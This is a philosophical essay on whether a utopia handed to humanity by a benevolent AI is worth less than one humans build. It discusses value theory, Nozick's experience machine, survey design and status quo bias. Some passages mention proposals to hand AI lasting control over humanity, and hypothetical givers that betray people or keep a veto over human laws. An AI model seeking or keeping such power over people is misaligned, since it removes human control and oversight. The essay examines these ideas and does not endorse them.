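# Gifted Utopias and the Value of Collective Self-Authorship

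## A utopia built by people and the same utopia given to them

A gifted utopia is an excellent world that people receive from another agent rather than create themselves. Many people feel that such a world would be worth less than the same world made by human beings, even if nobody in it lacked anything. Whether they are right, and what the feeling responds to, are questions for the theory of value, the part of ethics concerned with what is good and why. In recent discussion the imagined giver is usually a benevolent AI, but a god or an older civilisation would raise the same questions.

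Two worlds could reach the same utopia in different ways. In the built world, people create a good society over many generations. They cure diseases one at a time, after many failed trials. They fight wars, then slowly devise the courts and treaties that end war. They also write the novels and songs. In the given world, people at roughly the present stage of history switch on a benevolent AI, which within a few years gives them the same cures, peace, art and civil liberties. At some later date the two worlds match, and a child born in either can expect the same long life, read the same books and criticise the same government.

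The two worlds are alike in every present respect except what their inhabitants truly believe about the past. People in the built world know that their great-grandparents beat malaria, while people in the given world know that theirs did not. Removing this difference would mean deceiving at least one of the populations, which would introduce a new complaint.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offered a hopeful guess about a near future close to the given world. He imagined millions of copies of AI systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asked what they might do within five to ten years for disease, mental health, poverty and peace. By late 2026, people in and around the industry were openly arguing about handover, which means deliberately giving AI lasting control over humanity's direction. Teslo (2026),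 in *Handing over humanity*, reported that many people in San Francisco count it among the better outcomes. Amodei has denied wanting any surrender of human free will, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Such restraint may also do harm. If people keep the work of building a good world for themselves, some cures will come later, and anyone who has to wait for one is entitled to know what the delay achieves.

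### Three versions of the objection

The objection compares two worlds that are now alike in every respect, one built by people and the other given to them. It holds that the given world is worth less because people did not make it. This is a fairly modest claim. Someone who holds it can agree that the given world is wonderful, that it is far better than the actual world, and even that humanity should accept it. But someone who thinks the given world is worth less because it will probably collapse is making a different objection, even though the verdict is the same.

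*Does meaning require authorship?*, a short essay on Amodei's vision, says that for many people meaning comes from being a cause as well as from enjoying the results. If AI outdoes people at nearly everything, they may become the audience of history and no longer its authors. The essay's examples are a scientist who wants to make the discovery and a doctor who wants to save lives. But these are individuals' wishes about their own work, and nobody writes history alone, so the essay somewhat conflates a loss to individuals with a loss to humanity.

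It is also unclear what is supposed to be bad about the given utopia. It might be worse for its inhabitants, because living in a world that one's own people made is part of a good life, and they miss out on that, perhaps without noticing. It might contain less good even if nobody's life goes any worse. Or the objection might be to how it came about, since the giver, or whoever switched the giver on, may have had no right to do this to everyone, however well it turned out.

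On the usual view, being good for someone is different from being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of John, a villain whose health is good for him, although one might well think it bad that he is healthy. The distinction matters here because different people will live in the two worlds if the built one takes three centuries to finish and the given one takes a few years. The inhabitants of the given world would never have existed in the built one, so it is hard to see how the gift has left them worse off. At most, their lives go less well than other people's lives would have gone.

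That pushes the objector towards the claim that the given world is worse as a world, but some philosophers doubt that a world can be worse without being worse for someone. Christine Korsgaard, in *On Having a Good* (2014), defends the view that everything good is good for someone. Korsgaard concedes that one kind of case seems to count against this view. A world full of happy people and animals seems better than a world full of miserable ones, even if they are different people and animals and the happy world isn't better for anyone. Comparing the built world with the given one raises the same problem. If Korsgaard's view is right, an objector who says that the given world is poorer still has to identify someone whose good is missing from it.

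The objection to the giver's conduct avoids this difficulty, but it proves less. A giver might wrong humanity by imposing a world that is no worse for having been imposed, just as a stolen bicycle rides as well as a bought one. If the same world had come about by accident, nobody would have done wrong, and anyone who still felt that something was missing would have to say what it was.

### What collective self-authorship is

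Those who think the given utopia lacks something usually say it lacks collective self-authorship. A people, or humanity as a whole, has this when it shapes its own institutions, knowledge and direction through its own choices and work.

The author in this definition has to be a group that spans generations, because nearly everyone in the built world also received it from someone else. A girl born there in its last and best century did nothing to cure malaria or end war. If getting a good world from others were enough to spoil it, the built world would be spoiled for her too. The objector has to say that she belongs to the people who built it, in a way that the inhabitants of the given world do not belong with their AI, and that this membership is worth something. The objection depends heavily on this claim, which is not obviously true.

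Collective self-authorship is different from individual autonomy, which is a person's control over their own life. Everyone in the given utopia might freely choose their work, faith and friends, even though no human ever helped make the laws they live under. A people can also write its own constitution and use it to leave individuals very little freedom.

Achievement also differs from collective self-authorship. The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes its product. A people can shape its own institutions without that difficulty, for example by settling its form of government in one easy vote. Conscripts who dig a great canal under a foreign ruler's orders have achieved something, but it would be odd to say that they chose their country's direction.

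Collective self-authorship is most easily confused with present control, the power to change things from now on. The two worlds match in the present, so if people in the built world can rewrite their laws tomorrow, people in the given world can too. They could begin authoring their common life the morning after the gift arrives, but they cannot become the authors of the world as they found it. The comparison isolates this lack, which lies entirely in the past.

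### Value that depends on history

Both worlds serve their inhabitants equally well, so any extra value in the built one must be final value, the value something has for its own sake rather than for its usefulness. This final value must depend on history, because the two worlds differ only in their history. Some philosophers think final value cannot depend on history.

The doubt goes back to G. E. Moore, who in the early twentieth century proposed testing a thing's value by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. Thomas Hurka's *value theory* (2014) connects this test with a strict view on which a state's goodness in itself can depend only on its intrinsic properties, those that involve no relation to other states. A day in the built utopia and a day in the given one are the same when considered apart from everything earlier, so the strict view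 rules out the objection from the start. Hurka also describes a less strict view, on which a state's own goodness is whatever part of the world's overall goodness is located in it, and that part may depend on anything, including the past.

Korsgaard had earlier argued, in *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012; first published in 1983), that the strict view confuses two distinctions. The first is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. The second is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which comes from another source. "Intrinsic" and "instrumental" are therefore not opposites, and something can be good as an end although its goodness comes from outside it. One of Korsgaard's examples is a mink coat. Nobody would want one if human beings did not feel the cold, yet people who long for one would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka.

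Shelly Kagan's example is closer to the two worlds because it depends on an object's history. *Rethinking intrinsic value* (Kagan, 1998) considers the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order that freed slaves in the rebelling states. Kagan suggests that the world is richer for the pen's existence, even though it is no longer useful, and that destroying it would be a loss in itself. An identical pen without that history would not have this value. Kagan offers this cautiously, as a possibility that philosophers should leave open. If it is sound, the built world might likewise have a value that the given world lacks.

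Miles Tucker attacks Kagan's passage in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. By Kagan's own account, the pen owes its final value to its role as an instrument. Tucker objects that an instrument is valuable because what it brings about is valuable, so the pen's value derives from something else and is not final. He argues that this follows on each of the leading accounts of final value, and that people's attachment to such objects is a matter of sentimental value. A defender might answer that the pen's value is only partly derivative. Tucker replies that by this standard an ordinary knife would also have final value, since its usefulness depends partly on its own shape.

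The argument seems strong, and it also applies to the two utopias. If the built world is better because building it was good, then the goodness belongs to the building. The objector can accept this and still complain that the given world's history lacks something good for its own sake, namely generations of people shaping their common life. Even Moore could accept this complaint, because the whole course of a world includes its past, though a single day does not, and the two worlds' courses differ. But the objector must then concede that the finished given world is as good as its twin on the day of comparison, and that only its history is worse. People who feel that the gift is hollow want to say more than this, and they still need something like Kagan's claim about the pen.

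Those who claim that authorship adds value also need more than the feeling that it does. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, distinguishes the ways things have value from the ways people value them. A child may value a tattered teddy bear for its own sake even though the bear has no value at all. Langton also adds an attitude that Korsgaard's scheme left out. A man can treasure his wedding ring because of its link with his marriage, rather than as a tool or for its own sake. People might cherish the built world in the same way, for the sake of the ancestors who made it. A widespread preference for the built world is some evidence that authorship matters, but it does not settle whether authorship has value, as a marriage does, or is only valued, as the bear is.

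### The hedonist's denial

Hedonists, such as Epicurus and perhaps most famously John Stuart Mill, hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. For them, two worlds with the same pleasures and pains have the same value, whoever made them. Any difference in present pleasure, such as pride in one's ancestors, counts only as pleasure. If the past counts too, a hedonist will probably prefer the given world, because the builders went through centuries of disease and war that the gift cut short. This should also worry non-hedonists who place the value of authorship in a world's history, because they have to count the suffering in that history too.

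One can reject hedonism completely and still find nothing wrong with the given utopia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Moore thought it absurd to rank a world containing only pleasure above one that had slightly less pleasure but also had knowledge, love and beauty. Robert Nozick makes a similar point with his imagined machine, which feeds its user any experience they like. But the given utopia also has knowledge, love and beauty, and they are as real as in the built one, so neither argument does much to show that it is worse. William Frankena's well-known list of things good in themselves is among the broadest, and includes freedom, self-expression and "power and experiences of achievement", but it has no entry for a people's having made its own world.

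### Four rival explanations

Some doubters agree that the given utopia is worse but dispute that authorship is the reason. Gifts differ from things people make in many other ways, and people may be reacting to one of those differences instead. A difference that could explain the judgement in this way is called a confound.

Fragility is the most obvious one. A city might have perfect water but nobody who could mend the pumps if the AI failed. Dependence is a continuing need for the giver, and it can exist even where nothing is going to fail. For example, patients might have to return every month for a medicine that only the AI can make. Distrust is doubt about the giver's aims, as when people enjoy a long peace but cannot rule out that the AI keeps it for purposes of its own. Loss of control is the inability to change course, as when a country votes to alter its laws and the AI will not carry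 out the change.

A utopia that people build can have any of these problems, since people have often made fragile things and lost control of their own governments. A utopia given to them might have none. If it then no longer seemed worse than the same utopia built by people, the original objection was probably not about authorship.

Statements of the objection tend to mix concern about authorship with other concerns. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes power-seeking men who would hand "the pen that writes the story of our species" to a machine, which is clearly an objection about authorship. Within a few paragraphs, Zhou also writes that no single force deserves trust with authority over everyone, that a permanent peace would mean permanent losers, that people should never yield control of their minds, and that he does not consent. Either distrust or the loss of control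 would be enough to justify alarm about a real AI. Someone who shares Zhou's reaction therefore cannot tell from the reaction alone how much of it would remain if the giver were trustworthy, the recipients had agreed, and people could still change their minds.

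## How changing one feature at a time can isolate a value

One way to find out what people dislike about a gifted utopia is to imagine it again with a single feature changed. If their discomfort goes away when the giver is made trustworthy, it probably came from distrust.

In *A System of Logic*, Mill called this the method of difference and recommended it to scientists. An investigator looks for two cases that differ in only one circumstance, where an effect occurs in one case but not the other. That circumstance is then normally the cause of the effect or a necessary part of the cause. For example, a candle that burns in air goes out in pure nitrogen, which shows that it needs oxygen, but oxygen alone will not light a candle. Likewise, a world's origin might lower its value only when something else is also true of it.

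Moore's test goes further than changing one feature, since it involves imagining a thing existing entirely alone. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore imagined a very beautiful world and a very ugly one that nobody would ever see, and judged it better for the beautiful one to exist. But a world's origin cannot exist without the world, so it cannot be tested alone. One has to return to Mill's method and compare whole worlds that differ in their origin.

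Mill's investigator observes the two cases, whereas a philosopher invents them and reports a judgement. The philosopher can easily make the descriptions match by stating that the water is clean in both. But readers fill in any details the philosopher leaves out, and they may do so differently for each case.

### Nozick's three machines

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) is an early attempt to vary a gift in this way. The machine's users float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and believe it is all real. Nozick removes several ordinary reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them, and readers are told to ignore who will service the machines. He thinks people would still refuse, and concludes that something matters to them besides their experiences. He says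 they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone who has spent years in the tank has no traits such as courage or kindness.

Nozick then imagines a transformation machine that supplies what was missing by turning its users into whatever sort of person they would like to be. He is confident that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so something must matter besides experience and character. Perhaps people want to make a difference to the world, so he adds a result machine, which produces any result that its user would have produced and adds the user's contribution to any joint activity. Nozick does not work through the case of the result machine. He remarks that the most disturbing thing about the machines is that they live people's lives for them, and suggests that people may want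 to live actively themselves, in contact with reality.

The result machine is the closest of the three to the gifted utopia because its results are real. If its user would have cured malaria, the machine eliminates malaria. Nozick thinks the machines fail to supply something, but people in the gifted utopia don't obviously lack it. They write novels, raise children and vote in real elections, and nobody lives their lives for them. They lack only a past in which people made the world they live in, and none of Nozick's machines tests whether that matters. His machines also serve individuals, so at most they show that people want to author their own lives.

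Nozick's 1989 version of the story addresses rival explanations more carefully. The machines now come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", which is meant to deal with distrust. He also considers a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, so that users are no longer alone in it. He finds this less objectionable but still objectionable, which suggests that loneliness was only part of the original complaint.

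Each of these changes builds on the ones before it, so the series cannot show how much a change would have mattered in a different combination. A survey by Dan Weijers has the same weakness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of his respondents refused Nozick's original machine, but 55 per cent chose the machine when he asked instead about a stranger who had already spent half of his life in one. Weijers made three changes in sequence: cutting distractions from the story raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points, asking on behalf of a stranger raised it by another 12, and making the stranger's past half artificial raised it by 12 more. If he had introduced the stranger first, that change might have raised support by 5 points or 25, and finding out would require testing the changes in different combinations.

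### Four worlds and an interaction

The smallest test of this kind has two features and four worlds. Suppose someone rates the worlds below out of ten. The ratings are invented.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Built by people | 9 | 6 |
| Given to them | 8 | 3 |

The table shows how much origin matters when safety is held fixed. Origin makes a difference of 1 point when both worlds are safe and 3 points when both are unsafe. The 2-point difference between these effects is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on whether another is present. A careless objector might compare the safe built world with the unsafe given one and attribute the whole 6-point gap to origin, even though the worlds also differ in safety.

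Statisticians would write the ratings as a regression with an interaction term:

rating = 9 − 1 × given − 3 × unsafe − 2 × (given × unsafe)

Here "given" is 1 for a given world and 0 for a built one, and "unsafe" is 1 for an unsafe world and 0 for a safe one. A safe given world scores 9 − 1 = 8, and an unsafe given world scores 9 − 1 − 3 − 2 = 3. The careless objector's 6 points are therefore made up of 1 for origin, 3 for danger and 2 for the combination. With real respondents, the equation would also need an error term, because people disagree.

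The 1 in this equation is the effect of origin in safe worlds only, because safe worlds are coded as 0. If the analyst had coded the unsafe worlds as 0, the same ratings would have produced a 3 in that place. Averaging the two would suggest that origin lowers ratings by 2 points, which is true of neither kind of world. Surveys with many features often report averages like this, which could easily obscure whether authorship matters when nothing else is wrong.

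The comparison between the safe worlds matters most for that question. The extra 2 points are harder to interpret. People may especially resent a danger that somebody else has exposed them to. Or they may assume that the builders of an unsafe world would know how to repair it, while its recipients would need the giver to do so. In that case, "unsafe" describes a worse situation in the given world than in the built one, and the extra points reflect dependence on the giver.

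The size of the interaction also depends on the rating scale. If the step from 3 to 6 represents the same difference in value as the step from 8 to 9, there is no interaction, and the ratings can't rule this out. But if both safe worlds had scored 9, rescaling could not have removed the interaction, since equal ratings stay equal. A finding that origin matters only in unsafe worlds would therefore be more robust than the invented result.

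### Putting the question to a survey

No survey appears to have varied who built a good future while keeping the rest of it the same. The closest ones mix authorship with other features. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which covers attitudes to sharing the wealth from AI, includes a comment from someone who hopes to "have my destiny in my own hands". But the same person also predicts that most people would become addicted to games or something similar if their living expenses were covered, which is a worry about consequences. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that many Americans do not welcome a world in which AI does most of the work and people do what interests them. That world differs from the present one in who does the work, how people get their income and how they fill their days.

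Two recent studies are about individuals. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people who preferred an AI adviser to an AI that bargained for them overwhelmingly said they wanted to keep full control. People in the given utopia also have this kind of present control over their own affairs. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) covers nine everyday tasks that people might hand to an AI. Participants say why they would not want a task automated and, separately, how much they would trust an AI, a human worker or a team of both. A survey about utopias should also ask about trust separately, because the answers give some idea of how much of a refusal is distrust.

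The conjoint survey, in which respondents judge invented options whose features vary independently, is a better model for the overall design. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint survey in seven countries to study opinion on AI regulation. The proposals respondents judged varied in whether they favoured innovation or safety, public or private governance, and national or international authority. A survey about good futures could vary whether people made the world, whether it is safe, whether they understand how it works, whether they can undo it, and whether an outside agent can overrule their laws. Two settings for each feature would give 32 worlds.

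The last feature should be worded as "an outside agent has a veto", which could be true of either a given or a built world, rather than "the giver keeps some power", since a built world has no giver. Whether anyone asked for the gift has no equivalent in a built world, so the survey can vary it only among the given worlds, and its effect must be left out of the comparison with the built ones.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) can help estimate how many people this comparison would need. Its respondents imagined working for a technology company and coming to believe that the company's largest AI model had subjective experience. On a five-point scale from opposition to support, the public's answers had a standard deviation of about 1.3. Describing safeguards, instead of saying there were none, moved the average by almost a full point. Whether a world is built or given could easily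 have a smaller effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a quarter-point difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a survey would need about 425 people rating a built world and another 425 rating a given one.

Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 3,400 people, or 850 for each of four worlds, because an interaction is the difference between two differences that are each uncertain. An interaction half as big would take nearly 14,000 people. By this standard, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2021) were sensible to use 1,000 people in one study and 3,000 in another in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*. Asking each person to rate several worlds would reduce the number of people needed, but anyone who sees two nearly identical descriptions will guess what the survey is about. One remedy is to analyse everyone's first rating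 separately.

The survey should also check what people think they have read. It can ask who made the world, whether it could fail and whether its inhabitants can change their laws. Correct answers are not enough, because about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey seem to have disregarded something the story told them to assume. The survey should therefore also ask how likely the world is to collapse within a century. If people think the given world is more likely to collapse, even after reading that both are equally safe, some of the apparent effect of origin is due to fear. If given worlds confuse more people than built ones do, dropping everyone who fails these checks will leave two groups that are no longer alike. It is safer to screen people with a practice story before assigning them a world, and to publish the results for everyone as well.

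Respondents also need to be able to say that two worlds are equally good. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* asked people whether a man should choose a life in the machine or a real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when the two lives were equally pleasant, more than 90 per cent chose the real one, but notes that they could not answer that the lives were equal. A hedonist would have had to pick one at random. The same omission would invalidate a survey about built and given worlds, because "equal" is the main rival answer there.

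### When a feature matters only in company

Philosophers have long used matched pairs of cases to ask whether killing is worse than letting someone die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the best-known pair, from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks that Jones behaves as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Someone could argue in the same way that if a safe world people were given is as good as a safe world they built, a world's origin never matters.

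Kagan (1988) attacks this inference in *The additive fallacy*. It assumes that a feature that matters anywhere must make a difference everywhere, and Kagan traces this assumption to the idea that an overall verdict is the sum of separate contributions. He asks why the contributions should add up instead of, say, multiplying. If human authorship raised the value of whatever people made by a tenth, it would improve a utopia a good deal and do nothing for a world worth nothing. Kagan also points out that someone else might describe an equally well-matched pair in which killing does seem far worse. The two pairs would then prove contradictory conclusions about whether killing is worse.

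I think the objection leaves more of the method standing than it first appears to.

If two worlds differ only in origin and the built one is better, then origin sometimes matters, whether or not the values of a world's features simply add together. Finding no difference between two such worlds shows much less, because origin could still matter in other pairs. But the debate is about an excellent and safe utopia, and if origin made no difference there, a difference between ruined worlds would hardly help the objector.

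Frances Kamm agrees with Kagan that a feature can behave differently in different contexts, and calls this the Principle of Contextual Interaction. She also doubts that Smith and Jones are equivalent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asks what one could do to each man if it would bring the child back to life, and judges that one could kill Smith but not Jones. Asking a second question may expose a difference that the first one missed. We could ask someone who calls the two utopias equal to imagine that everyone in the given one gets an extra week of healthy life. If the worlds were equal before, the given one should now be better. Anyone who still hesitates probably did not think them exactly equal.

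Scott Hill argues that Rachels matched his cases badly. Jones could have killed his cousin or let him die, while Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. The comparison between the two utopias may have a similar flaw. People in the given world could perhaps have built it themselves, but nobody offered the builders a gift. If the builders had instead turned down the gift and then spent three centuries building the same thing, both populations would have had the same choice. But the builders would then be responsible for every death the gift would have prevented, so the cases still wouldn't match perfectly.

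Moore had another reason for doubting that values add up. He held that some wholes are organic unities, whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the example of tasty ingredients that combine to make a disgusting dish. Moore and Kamm would explain the 2 extra points in the invented ratings differently, and the ratings fit both explanations. For Moore, a part keeps its own value in every whole, so being given lowers the rating by 1 point in both columns, and its combination with being unsafe lowers it by the other 2. For Kamm, being given can itself count for more in one context than in another.

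Brown's argument suggests that little hangs on the choice. He starts with the simplest version of additivity, on which the value of two facts together is the sum of their separate values:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

If Y is the same fact as X, then "X and X" is just X, so v(X) = 2v(X), and every fact has a value of zero. The rule fails because it counts overlapping facts twice. Brown replaces it with one that counts only what Y adds to X:

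v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

The new rule puts almost no limits on the values of whole situations. It even allows the view, which Brown takes from Kant, that happiness makes things better when a person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Brown adds that only things that can exist on their own have values that matter in practice. Just as a red thing must be some particular shade of red, a world that is given must also be safe or unsafe. If Brown is right, the four ratings matter, and it makes little practical difference how we divide them between origin and safety.

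### Status quo bias and people born in the given world

Everyone who judges the two utopias lives in a world that people largely made for themselves, and may simply prefer what is familiar. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the way things are. In one of its examples, Californian electricity customers chose between reliable service and cheaper service with more power cuts. About 60 per cent of those who had reliable service preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent wanted the cheaper service. Most of those who had the cheaper service also preferred to keep it, and few wanted the reliable service.

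The same bias may explain some of the resistance to Nozick's machine. Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already in one and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really millionaire artists in Monaco. The 13 per cent is a poor measure of bias, since most people would rather not be in prison. The 54 per cent is well below the 84 per cent who refused to plug in when Weijers asked, which suggests that familiarity matters. But bias towards the status quo cannot explain why a majority was still willing to leave the only life they knew.

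Bostrom and Ord propose a test for such cases. When people think it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence, one should ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level happens to be best. They may have a good explanation, for example that change can be burdensome or risky, or that evolution may already have found the best level. If they don't, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

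The test needs a feature that comes in degrees, and origin can be described that way, as the share of humanity's cures, laws and art that it made for itself. We can then ask people who would regret a smaller share whether they would welcome a larger one, even if it meant giving up some of the help people now get from machines. Some would say yes, and their view passes the test. Bostrom and Ord make the same allowance for Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

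Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test. Suppose poison in the water is about to damage everyone's brain, and people take a treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison is disappearing. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stop people becoming cleverer, so it seems the treatment would have been good even without the poison. Similarly, suppose an AI replaces hospitals after an earthquake, and people later rebuild their own. Surely they should not then demolish the AI's hospitals. But this shows only that the gift is worth having, which the objector can accept. The objection here is that a state's value can depend on how it came about, a possibility that Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote they mainly set aside.

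A reversal aimed at origin has to start with people born in the given world. They cannot change their past, and tearing everything down to rebuild it would bring back the diseases. But they could learn that they were wrong about their past. Suppose historians in the given world discover that the records are false, and that people, not an AI, ended malaria and wrote the constitution. Historians in the built world discover the opposite. If each population is sorry to lose the history it grew up with, the preference for a built world is probably attachment to the familiar. If people in both worlds would rather have had ancestors who built it, status quo bias is not the explanation. They might still prefer that history because a people that has built a utopia once could presumably do it again without help. To rule this out, the historians would have to add that nothing they found makes the present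 any safer.

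## Gifts that cannot fail and givers who leave

People can have good reason to refuse a gifted utopia even if they don't care who makes the world. Suppose the given world is worth 100 if all goes well and −1,000 if the giver betrays everyone or the whole arrangement collapses. The world that people would otherwise build is worth 80, a figure that already allows for the delay and for its own dangers. These numbers are invented, and they include nothing for authorship. If p is the chance of disaster, the gift is worth exactly as much as the alternative when

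100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 80

which gives p = 20/1,100, or about 1.8 per cent. If the risk is any higher, it is rational to refuse.

A small annual risk is enough to reach that limit. A world with one chance in 5,000 of collapsing each year has almost a 2 per cent chance of collapsing within a century. The limit depends heavily on how bad the disaster would be. It would be 10 per cent for a disaster valued at −100, and about 0.2 per cent for one valued at −10,000.

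Suppose a second person agrees with all this but thinks human authorship adds 5 points, making the built alternative worth 85. She should refuse the gift once the risk passes about 1.4 per cent, so the two people make the same choice unless the risk is between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent. They both accept a perfectly safe gift. Outside that range, they disagree only when comparing two finished worlds that are equally safe and otherwise equally good, where her 5 points are the only difference. A test of whether people value authorship should therefore ask which world is better, because asking whether they would take the gift mostly measures how dangerous they think it is.

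### Suspicion of generous offers

People tend to suspect unusually generous offers even when nobody has mentioned a danger. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, by the psychologist Andrew Vonasch and his colleagues, describes ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran, in which very high wages, very cheap flights and free money all put people off. The paper calls the drawbacks people imagine "phantom costs". RNZ's *Too good to be true?* reports that when a stranger offered participants a cookie and money for eating it, some wondered whether someone had poisoned the cookie or spat on it, or whether they would owe the stranger a favour.

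Robots arouse the same suspicion. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, asked 664 Americans to imagine looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar area. A man or one of five robots points out a free space and, in half the versions, also offers $10 to anyone who parks there. The offer raised average suspicion from 3.10 to 4.55 on a seven-point scale, and fewer people chose to park there. The man aroused more suspicion than the robots, but the money added about the same amount in both cases. Among equally suspicious people, the money made parking more likely. Suspicion therefore seems to account for the whole drop, although the researchers measured suspicion but did not manipulate it.

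A gifted utopia is a far more generous offer than $10, and the usual story explains it only by the giver's benevolence, which a suspicious reader doubts. A duller reason might work better. According to Scientific American, people became more willing to book a suspiciously cheap flight when they learned that the seats were very uncomfortable, which explained the low price. A story about a gifted utopia could likewise say that engineers designed the giver for this one job.

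### Three safer gifts

The simplest way to deal with fragility is to suppose a guarantee that the giver's machines will never break down and the giver will never turn on anyone. Fear of collapse is then no reason to think less of the given world, and distrust no longer serves a practical purpose. Dependence remains, since patients may still need the AI to supply their medicine, even if it never runs out. People who cannot look after themselves may well live like permanent children, but people who had built their own utopia and forgotten how it worked would be just as helpless.

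It is better to guarantee that the given world is exactly as likely to last as the built one than to promise that nothing will ever go wrong. The stronger promise would mean that people could never vote for a ruinous law or start a war, as people in the built world can, so it would take away some of their control. Readers may also find equal risk easier to believe than no risk at all.

If people could repair everything themselves and taught their children to do the same, the water would still run after the giver stopped helping. They would no longer depend on the giver, but they could still object to domination, because they would be living beside a being that could take everything back, even if it never did.

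Making the gift maintainable also creates a new problem, because maintaining a world partly shapes it. After two centuries, people will have replaced every pump and rewritten many of the laws. If a reader feels better about the gift at that point, it could be because nobody needs the giver any more, or because people have by then made much of their world themselves. The comparison is cleanest on the morning of the handover, when people can repair everything but haven't yet repaired anything.

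A departed giver hands over a world that people can maintain, then leaves forever or ceases to exist. Both parts are necessary. If the giver left behind pumps that nobody could mend, its departure would make the world more fragile. But if people can run the world, the departure ends the giver's power over them, and they don't have to worry about what it will do next. They might still worry that it hid a flaw in the water system that takes eighty years to appear, so the guarantee has to cover the gift as well as the giver's conduct. The story should also explain the departure, because a benefactor who vanishes overnight is suspicious. For example, its designers might have built it to run for ten years and then switch off.

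The giver's departure is the clearest of the three tests because it removes the giver without changing how the world began. If people then stop minding the gift, they were probably objecting to the giver's power or to their need for the giver. Neither can be the reason if they mind just as much as before.

The giver's departure also makes the two worlds more alike. People born late in either world inherit it from founders who are gone, and they can change it. The objector can still complain that nobody asked the AI for its gift, but that complaint is about permission and would apply equally to a gift from human strangers. The only other argument against the departed giver's world is the value of belonging to the people who built one's world.

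### Walzer's chemical

The closest published case seems to be in Michael Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), an essay against military intervention in other countries. Walzer imagines an Algeria whose revolution has produced a brutal religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's own history. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if put in the Algerian water supply, would turn everyone there into a Swedish-style social democrat, with the knowledge, ability and will to create a regime that respects civil liberties and treats women as equals. Walzer designed the case to set aside the harms of using force. He assumes that Swedish social democracy is much better than what the Algerians have, but he is still certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical.

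Fragility and dependence cannot explain Walzer's verdict, because the Swedes would not need to stay and the Algerians could run the new regime themselves. His own explanation is close to collective self-authorship. He says that the Algerians' religion and politics have a value for them that outsiders cannot override, and that the slow political struggle by which a people changes its own institutions is valuable even when its results are disappointing.

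But the chemical does more than provide good institutions. It erases the Algerians' political and religious culture, so that they feel no loss, and it changes their minds without their consent. Most people would condemn that even if they thought authorship worthless. Walzer's verdict is also about what the Swedes may do, so it leaves open how good the new Algeria would be. In a case closer to that of the departed giver, the Swedes would leave the Algerians' beliefs alone, supply working courts and hospitals that the Algerians could run, and then withdraw. Walzer might well object to that too, but his certainty about the chemical doesn't extend to it.

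### Whether readers believe the guarantee

All of these tests assume that readers accept what the story tells them. Weijers's survey in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) gives some idea of how often they don't. In August 2012 he surveyed four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven stories, made a choice and gave the main reason for it. Of the 79 students who read about Nozick's original machine, 66 (84 per cent) refused it.

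Weijers then sorted these refusals by the reasons people gave. About a third disregarded part of the story, which he calls imaginative resistance. Some of these students worried that the machine would malfunction, and others doubted that it would provide the promised happiness. Another 10 per cent showed overactive imagination, meaning they added something the story does not contain. Weijers put people who found the machine "scary or unnatural" in this group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing, which seems right. A survey about utopias could easily make the same mistake, because a reader who calls the given world unnatural may mean that it matters where a world comes from.

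Even if we discard both groups, about 37 students who refused the machine remain, compared with 13 who chose it, so roughly three-quarters of those left still prefer reality. This estimate doesn't exclude any of the 13 who also misread the story. Disbelief therefore enlarged the majority in Weijers's survey, but most students preferred reality even without it. The same could be true of the gifted utopia, though nobody has checked.

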